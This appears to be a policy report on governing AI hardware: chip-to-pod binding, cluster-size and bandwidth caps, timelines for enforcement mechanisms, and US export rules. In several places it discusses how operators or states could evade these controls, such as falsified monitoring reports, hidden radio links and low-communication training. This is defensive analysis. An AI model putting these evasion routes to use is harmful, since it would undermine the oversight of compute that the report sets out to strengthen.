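Setting the minimum at more than half of the original chips prevents two separated parts of a pod from both running. In a 72-chip pod, each chip would need a working group of at least 37, including itself. If someone steals a four-chip tray, those four chips stop working and the other 68 carry on. Someone who steals 40 chips gets a working group, but the 32 left behind stop, which the owner and the authority would soon notice. The rule also tolerates ordinary failures. Even if 18 chips failed over three years and nobody replaced them, the remaining 54 would be well above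 the minimum.

A time limit would stop a thief from connecting a stolen tray to its old pod over the internet. If answers had to arrive within 10 microseconds, the other chips could be no more than 1.5 kilometres away.

The binding check has to run inside each chip, because a thief could leave a rack controller behind. Each chip needs a random number generator, a protected list of keys and a switch that the owner can't bypass, which are much the same parts as a chip-level licence needs. Each chip also needs a private key to prove its identity to the others, whereas Petrie's embedded off-switches contain only the authority's public key. An attacker who extracted enough private keys could imitate the missing members of a pod.

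The design would also complicate repairs and resale. The authority would have to sign a new list whenever a technician replaced a chip, and release the chips individually if the owner wanted to sell them separately. Petrie and colleagues' open research questions include a simpler version of the problem, which is how to pair an accelerator securely with its own guarantee processor.

Binding doesn't protect against the theft of a whole pod, because all 72 chips would still be together. The authority would have to stop renewing their licence. Binding complements the licence by disabling a missing tray within minutes, even if nobody has reported it.

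### Fixed sets and a maximum cluster size

An owner can join pods without moving any chips or breaking any seals. Each pod may have a valid licence for answering customers' questions while the joined pods train a new model.

Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set" in a 2024 paper for RAND on features that could exempt chips from export controls. The manufacturer would build a small group of chips that communicate with one another at full speed but can't easily connect to chips outside the group. A buyer could run models on the set, but would struggle to combine thousands of sets for training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes fixed sets among the technical tools for an international pause on large training runs, alongside offline licences and limits on the number of operations.

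Petrie and colleagues turn the idea into a rule that guarantee processors could enforce without fixing the groups at the factory:

1. By default, each chip exchanges data with all other chips only at very low speed.
2. The owner asks a set of chips to form a cluster.
3. The chips confirm that they all have the same list of members, and that their combined speed in operations per second is below a limit.
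4. They then communicate at full speed with one another, and still only slowly with everything else.

The slow limit could be an average over several days, so the owner can load data quickly at the start of a job and remove the results quickly at the end. Petrie and colleagues would allow faster transfers of data that only the same cluster can decrypt, such as backups. They would also let a regulator lift the limits for an approved task, such as running a model known to be safe.

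If chips can be regrouped, rather than staying in sets fixed at the factory, a chip could carry results in its memory from one cluster to another. Clearing its memory whenever its group changes would prevent this.

Petrie and colleagues suggest two ways to choose the maximum size. One is to make it so small that people could not feasibly train a dangerous model by combining many unlicensed clusters. The other is to look at how large a cluster people could already build from unregulated chips, since a limit far below that size would achieve little.

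The needs of inference push the limit upwards. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) puts the practical limit for pods with electrical links at one rack, or about 72 to 144 GPUs, and argues that optical links would allow more than 1,152. If operators come to depend on pods of that size for inference, a rule that allows them will also allow more training inside each one. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, a pod could perform the following in 90 days:

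| Chips in the pod | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 72 | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| 1,152 | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 9,600 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |

The middle row is just below the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the last is well above it. A limit of one pod per cluster would therefore be strict for Nvidia's racks but would hardly restrict Google's superpods.

### Capping the connections between pods

A cap on outside connections can also be added to existing hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes network equipment with a physical switch between a fast setting and a very slow one. An inspector or a camera could check the setting without learning anything about the models. This approach works with chips that have no governance features, but the verifier needs access to the building. A government that left the treaty could also replace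 the equipment.

The proposal relies on the large difference between the data that training and inference send across the edge of a pod. Scher and Thiergart calculate it for Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on pods of 128 H100s:

- **Training:** each pod sends about 812 GB of gradients per step and receives as much. A step takes 6.2 seconds, which gives 131 GB per second in each direction.
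- **Inference:** the pod processes about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits each, that is 85 kilobytes per second.

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. But developers can reduce the communication in training by letting each pod train by itself for many steps before it exchanges results with the others, and by compressing what it sends. Scher and Thiergart assume that each method reduces the traffic a hundredfold, which brings training down to 13.1 megabytes (MB) per second. They suggest a cap of 1 megabit (0.125 MB) per second in each direction. Inference would fit under the cap, but training would take about 100 times as long even with both methods, so a 90-day run would last 25 years.

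At that speed, however, loading Llama into the pod would take 75 days. Averaging the cap over a few days wouldn't help, because three days' allowance would be only 32 GB. Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, suggest sending model files through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them first. They also point out that loading a model moves data in only one direction, whereas training needs both. A pod therefore couldn't send out its gradients over a fast connection that only let data in.

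The cap also needs an enclosure, because a small hidden transmitter could get around it. Scher and Thiergart note that a link of 500 megabits per second, about as fast as a 5G phone connection, could be enough for a pod to join a training run. They suggest putting each pod inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closer to their limit of 1 MB per second, peaking at about 0.7 MB. Videos caused less traffic because they took longer to generate.

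They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, a method in which the servers exchange results only occasionally, here every 500 steps. This reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected the run because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB per second.

The result supports the claim that training and inference look different on a network, but it is a weak test of security. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say an average developer could falsify its reports there. They also describe their DiLoCo run as a naive attempt at evasion. A hard cap would be more reliable than an alarm because it would slow the exchanges whether or not anyone noticed them. At two bytes per parameter, sending one full set of results for the 8-billion-parameter model at 1 MB per second would take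 about four and a half hours.

### How well training works over slow connections

Scher and Thiergart review several experiments with low-communication training:

- DiLoCo matched ordinary training on a model with 150 million parameters when the groups exchanged results every 500 steps.
- On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, a version of DiLoCo did slightly worse than ordinary training with an exchange every 125 steps, and worse still with one every 500.
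- A compression method reduced the size of gradients 117-fold without loss, but only in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model.
- A method that splits one model across sites made good use of its GPUs on a 1-billion-parameter model with connections of 500 megabits per second.

A larger example is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that Prime Intellect trained on computers on three continents in 2024. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* reports that the run used 36% to 41% of the chips' peak speed. Meta's run for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, on a single fast network, used 38% to 43%. Spreading the chips across continents therefore reduced efficiency only slightly for a model of 10 billion parameters.

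All of these models are far smaller than Large 4 or Kimi K3, and none of the experiments combined a hundredfold reduction in exchanges with a hundredfold compression on a large model. Scher and Thiergart call their combined estimate rough. It is still a sensible basis for a cap, because a cap that assumes no progress in training methods could soon be useless.

Inference has changed too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a rack of 72 current GPUs running DeepSeek R1 processes up to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At two bytes per token, the whole rack would need about 1.4 MB per second, eleven times Scher and Thiergart's cap. Training a model of that size would need about 134 GB per second in each direction with ordinary methods, or 13.4 MB per second with the same ten-thousandfold reduction. A cap just high enough for inference would make training only about ten times slower, so a 90-day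 run would take about two and a half years, instead of 25 years under Scher and Thiergart's cap.

Compression could make up some of the difference, although images don't compress nearly as well as text. Scher and Thiergart think text could take up less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, the rack's traffic would fall to 0.09 MB per second, which is under their original cap. The operator would need extra processing to compress and decompress the text.

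### A looser cap and larger models

Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology, proposes a much looser cap of 1 gigabit (125 MB) per second for a 72-GPU rack. It estimates that requests with many images could bring in 30 to 60 MB per second, and wants a cap that honest operators won't notice. The table compares the estimates.

| Traffic or cap, in each direction | MB per second |
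|---|---|
| Text inference, Llama on 128 H100s (Scher and Thiergart) | 0.085 |
| Scher and Thiergart's cap | 0.125 |
| Text inference, DeepSeek R1 on 72 newer GPUs (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 1.4 |
| Low-communication training, Llama (Scher and Thiergart) | 13.1 |
| Image-heavy requests to a 72-GPU rack (Lucid Computing) | 30–60 |
| Lucid Computing's cap | 125 |
| Ordinary training, Llama (Scher and Thiergart) | 131,000 |

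On these estimates, no single cap allows image-heavy inference and also slows low-communication training of a model the size of Llama. As Scher and Thiergart suggest, an authority could set a strict cap for pods that handle text, and a looser cap with closer supervision for pods that handle images. But then it would have to decide how many pods need the looser cap.

Lucid relies on limits to memory as well as bandwidth. It assumes that current frontier models have about 6 trillion parameters and estimates that training one ten times larger would take 480 terabytes of memory, as much as 36 racks have, even with a memory-efficient method. Most low-communication methods wouldn't work because they need a full copy of the model in each pod. The remaining methods divide the model among pods, which then have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Lucid proposes obstructing this further with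 a router that sends each incoming request to a random pod, so that one pod couldn't reliably reach another.

Lucid concludes that training the larger model would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as usual. Nobody has built or attacked the system, and an AI research tool produced the estimates. With a cap of 10 gigabits per second, the penalty would be a tenth as large.

The design offers much less protection against training smaller models, as Lucid acknowledges. Training Llama takes about 6.5 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, less than half of the 13.5 terabytes in one of Lucid's pods. Each pod could hold a full copy, and traffic from low-communication training would be about a tenth of the cap. Random routing helps little, because it matters less which pod receives an update when every pod has the same model.

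Honest operators would also have to reorganise their work. Lucid's pods could only answer requests, so any web searches or programs that a model calls for would have to run elsewhere. Random routing would mean resending the full text of a conversation with every new message.

Some kinds of training may need little communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a cap would prevent reinforcement learning, which is largely inference. The main obstacle would be sending each pod the updated model. Mistral's 610 GB file for Large 4 would take about 80 minutes to load under Lucid's cap and 56 days under Scher and Thiergart's. Neither cap would affect training that fits inside one pod.

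### One licence per chip, per pod or per large group

An authority that mainly wants to stop smuggling needs a check in every chip, because chips and trays are useful outside their pods. It doesn't necessarily need a separate licence for each chip, since chips that do their own checks can share one. Binding can disable any that go missing before the next renewal, and the authority can leave individual chips out of the next licence. This arrangement suits inference if the chips have the necessary circuits. For older chips without them, a pod licence works only as well as the enclosure and the inspections do.

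Licensing only groups above a certain size would spare universities and small companies most of the paperwork. It would require a mechanism in each chip, because chips that could freely join others could form groups above the limit without a license. The main drawback is that smuggled chips would still work in small groups, and a single chip can already run some capable models.

Petrie and colleagues would limit a cluster's operations per second, which is reasonable for training but doesn't reliably indicate which models the cluster can run. Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that pods of four chips could prevent the efficient use of large models, because even eight H100s couldn't hold Llama at two bytes per parameter. Four GB300s now have 1,152 GB of memory, enough for Llama at that precision. To prevent small groups of chips from running large models, an authority should limit each group's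 total memory and review the limit as compression improves.

A licence for a large training run has to cover all the pods that work together on it. A bandwidth cap can make it harder to hide such a run among pods licensed for inference, especially if the model is too large to train in one pod. If the model fits in one pod, the authority would also need a count of operations that follows the data from pod to pod, or inspections that can show what the pods are doing.

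## How soon each design could be in use

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a mechanism built into new AI chips would take about four to eight years to reach nearly all the hardware that matters for frontier AI. They think a tamper-evident enclosure for existing machines could be ready in one to three years. The longer estimate includes the time older chips take to lose their importance, so the gap in readiness is smaller than the difference between the two estimates.

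### Mechanisms built into the chip

The estimate for chips has two parts:

1. Changing all the leading chip designs takes 1 to 4 years. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but Petrie and Aarne mention reports that a major change takes about three years from design to release.
2. Once the new chips are on sale, it takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation is no longer useful for frontier development. This figure comes from an analysis by Epoch AI.

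In total, the process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. If Nvidia started in January 2027, the process would end between September 2030 and late 2034.

Older chips matter less over time mainly because total computing power keeps growing. Epoch AI found that the combined computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every 10 months. At that pace, the chips already in use when a new generation arrives would make up about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years, even if none of them broke. If doubling took 20 months, their share would fall to about 11% after 5.4 years and 4% after 7.8 years. Petrie and Aarne warn that growth may slow after 2030, when AI could need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

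A chip too old for frontier training can still run a small model by itself. A licence requirement meant to cover all use of AI chips would therefore take longer to become effective than one aimed at the largest training runs.

In 2024, CNAS similarly estimated that development would take 18 months to 4 years and wide deployment another 4 years, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites this estimate. Onni Aarne co-wrote both reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

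### Firmware within a year

A firmware update avoids most of this delay because it can reach chips that customers already own. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, with deployment possible within a year. He thought the work was probably simpler than adding the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced on some of its graphics cards in 2021. Those limits had to recognise a particular kind of computation, whereas a licence check only has to turn the whole chip on or off.

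These are rough estimates of engineering time, made without access to the chips' internal designs. They don't include the time needed to pass a law or get the manufacturer's agreement. The result would be open to physical attack. Its main advantage is that an authority could start issuing licences while engineers worked on stronger hardware, and later chips could use the same licence format.

### How the mechanisms rate in 2026

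*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates each of its 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. The table shows the ratings most relevant to chips, pods and buildings.

| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Deployable now |
| Detecting large clusters by their power use | Deployable now |
| Checking a chip's location with software | Near-term |
| Limiting cluster size with outside network equipment | Near-term |
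| Remote attestation and licensing, using security features already on sale | Near-term |
| The same, secure against a state with physical access | Needs research and development |
| Embedded off-switches, flexHEG and licences that hardware enforces | Needs research and development |
| Limits on networking built into the chip | Speculative |

"Near-term" means that the mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research. "Needs research and development" means that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. One researcher assigned these ratings based on their own reading of published work, and chose the more cautious rating where sources conflicted.

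Location checks are further along than licences, partly because they need little new equipment. The paper cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers to time chips' replies would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The list has no separate entry for a sealed pod, but its two entries on networking suggest that a limit outside the chip could be in use sooner than one inside it. An authority could restrict the cables and switches around a group of chips fairly soon, but nobody has a clear plan for building the same restriction into the chips.

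### Why larger enclosures could come sooner

Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be faster to design and deploy because they don't have to fit so closely around a particular chip. A case for one accelerator has to suit its shape, power supply and cooling, while a cabinet mainly has to fit the rack. Nvidia's 72-chip machine follows an openly published rack standard called MGX, so an outside company could in principle build cabinets for it without learning anything secret about the chips. The standard wouldn't help with Google's superpods or Huawei's 160-cabinet system, which would need their own designs.

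Other parts of Nvidia's rack are also fairly easy to replace or add to:

- Each tray has eight slots for storage drives. Some may be free, and a guarantee processor could plug into one.
- The module that manages each server is a plug-in part, so an operator could swap it for one that enforces governance rules. It isn't on the main data path, though, and an attacker may find its readings easier to falsify.
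- Amazon already uses its own network cards in these racks in place of Nvidia's.

All of these changes need the cooperation of data centre operators. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would typically tolerate an extra cost of 1% to 2%, or 5% if regulations required it, and might accept 20% with strong support from senior decision-makers.

The enclosure is also a small part of the work. Petrie and Aarne outline a programme costing $10 million to $100 million that would produce a working flexHEG system with a tamper-evident enclosure. Their estimates of the labour are as follows:

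| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Accurate records of what the accelerators compute | About 24 |
| Automatic checks of those records against the rules | 14 or more |

The total is 52 to 92 person-years or more, not counting the work of combining the parts and testing them on a real cluster. The enclosure is at most about a fifth of this. An enclosed pod would still need software to check the records and a trusted processor in its gateway, so choosing a larger enclosure shortens only part of the programme.

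If the parts fit existing machines easily, Petrie and Aarne think deployment could follow within two to four years. If they don't, deployment has to wait for the chip designers, and the estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years applies again.

### What a pod would still lack

The estimate of one to three years covers only tamper evidence, which is enough for verification if both sides also trust the gateway and agree on how to supervise repairs.

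A licence that must bind an uncooperative owner also needs a tamper response or a lock in each chip. Petrie and Aarne give no date for an enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state, and they leave it out of their main programme. They suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether it is feasible. A lock in each chip depends on new chip designs. Pods therefore have a clear head start for verification, but may have little or none for this kind of licensing.

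The first new chips with locks could arrive about as early as retrofitted equipment, since changing the chip designs takes one to four years. Retrofitting saves the most time when older machines must also be covered.

### Prototypes and funding

In an April 2025 report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, Petrie and Aarne mentioned an existing flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail from outside. These measurements could help to identify the type of work the accelerator is doing and expose false reports, but a complete system would also have to protect the measuring device and control the accelerator.

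A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed flexHEG among the mechanisms without a working prototype. Companies already sell some of the parts, including small tamper-responsive enclosures for cryptographic processors and Nvidia's confidential computing for a whole rack.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG in large-scale use by 2027. Companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030, and AI developers might keep using the hardware in them long afterwards. A retrofit programme that began in January 2027 and took two to four years would finish between 2029 and 2031, when much of that construction would be complete.

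### Chips and computers in US export law

A legal requirement could bring any of these designs into use sooner. The table shows the main American measures as of early December 2026, none of which requires an operating licence.

| Measure | Status | Favours | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export categories 3A090 and 4A090 | In force | The chip | An export licence |
| January 2026 rule on sales to China | In force | The chip | An export licence, product testing and customer checks |
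| November 2026 rule on remote access | In force | The system | An export licence and customer checks |
| AI Overwatch Act | Awaiting passage | The chip | A temporary ban on some sales |
| Chip Security Act | Awaiting passage | Neither | Location verification |

The export rules list advanced chips under category 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, traces this arrangement to an October 2022 rule. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains that other products containing these chips fall under matching entries marked ".z". An exporter therefore can't avoid the controls by putting the chips in a server.

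The thresholds still apply to the chip. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090, and an H100's is about 16,000. A rack falls under 4A090 because of the chips it contains, regardless of how many there are or how fast the links between them are.

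The January 2026 rule works the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) now reviews sales to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for products with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and safeguards against unauthorised remote use, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

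Bills in Congress have mostly followed the same approach. In January, a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill that sets two thresholds of chip power, one for requiring an export licence and one for banning sales to certain countries (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

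### A limit on a data centre's total computing power

The November 2026 rule comes closest to regulating by cluster size. It requires an export licence if a supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. This applies even if the company owns none of the hardware. The limit covers one data centre or several linked ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Linked sites include those that share resources or balance work between them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

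The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 H100s. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 B200s, fewer than five racks of 72, would reach the limit. At the speed xAI's H100s appear to have sustained for Grok 4, 750 H100s could perform about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a third of the European threshold for systemic risk.

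Unusually for an export control, the rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre later starts giving a restricted company that much access, it needs permission to continue. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence, or until 17 February 2027 if the period runs from 19 November. Like an operating licence, the rule makes a use of the hardware conditional on permission, but the hardware doesn't check for it and would keep running if the operator ignored the rule.

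Enforcement relies on paperwork. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres who their customers are, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Exporters must also report the products, quantities and TPP every month for some shipments to American companies in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. No device measures how much computing power a customer uses. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of several data centres, and the authorities might never learn that it had linked them.

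The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Two older American initiatives also covered groups of chips. The executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 set a reporting threshold for clusters with fast networking and a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to more than 600 racks of B200s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal, prompted by a BIS request for comments, to limit chips' communication outside an approved pod to less than 1 GB per second. That limit would have favoured the pod more clearly than any measure in the table.

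### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The leaders had not yet released the final text, but people familiar with the talks said the changes were minimal.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that go abroad. The mechanism would have to help establish whether anyone has illegally diverted the product, as far as practicable with the techniques available at the time. It could use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and the definition also includes periodic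 audits at the buyer's site.

The Act applies to individual products, but Commerce could accept either a signal from each chip or an inspector's count of the racks in a building, so both chip-level and system-level designs could qualify. Exporters would have to report any product that failed the check and any evidence of tampering or falsified locations.

Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random, so an operator could prepare for them. The concern is reasonable, but the quoted definition doesn't prevent Commerce from ordering surprise visits. Rehman also points out that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the first requirement.

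Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could then require them within another two years, but wouldn't have to. If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027 and any stronger one by December 2030. By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, a chip maker that started work in January 2027 would have its new designs ready between January 2028 and January 2031, so the December 2030 deadline is realistic in all but the slowest case.

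Bill Foster's planned bill would go further and require operating licences. If Congress passed it in mid-2027 and chip makers started at once, older chips would lose their importance for frontier development between about 2031 and 2035.
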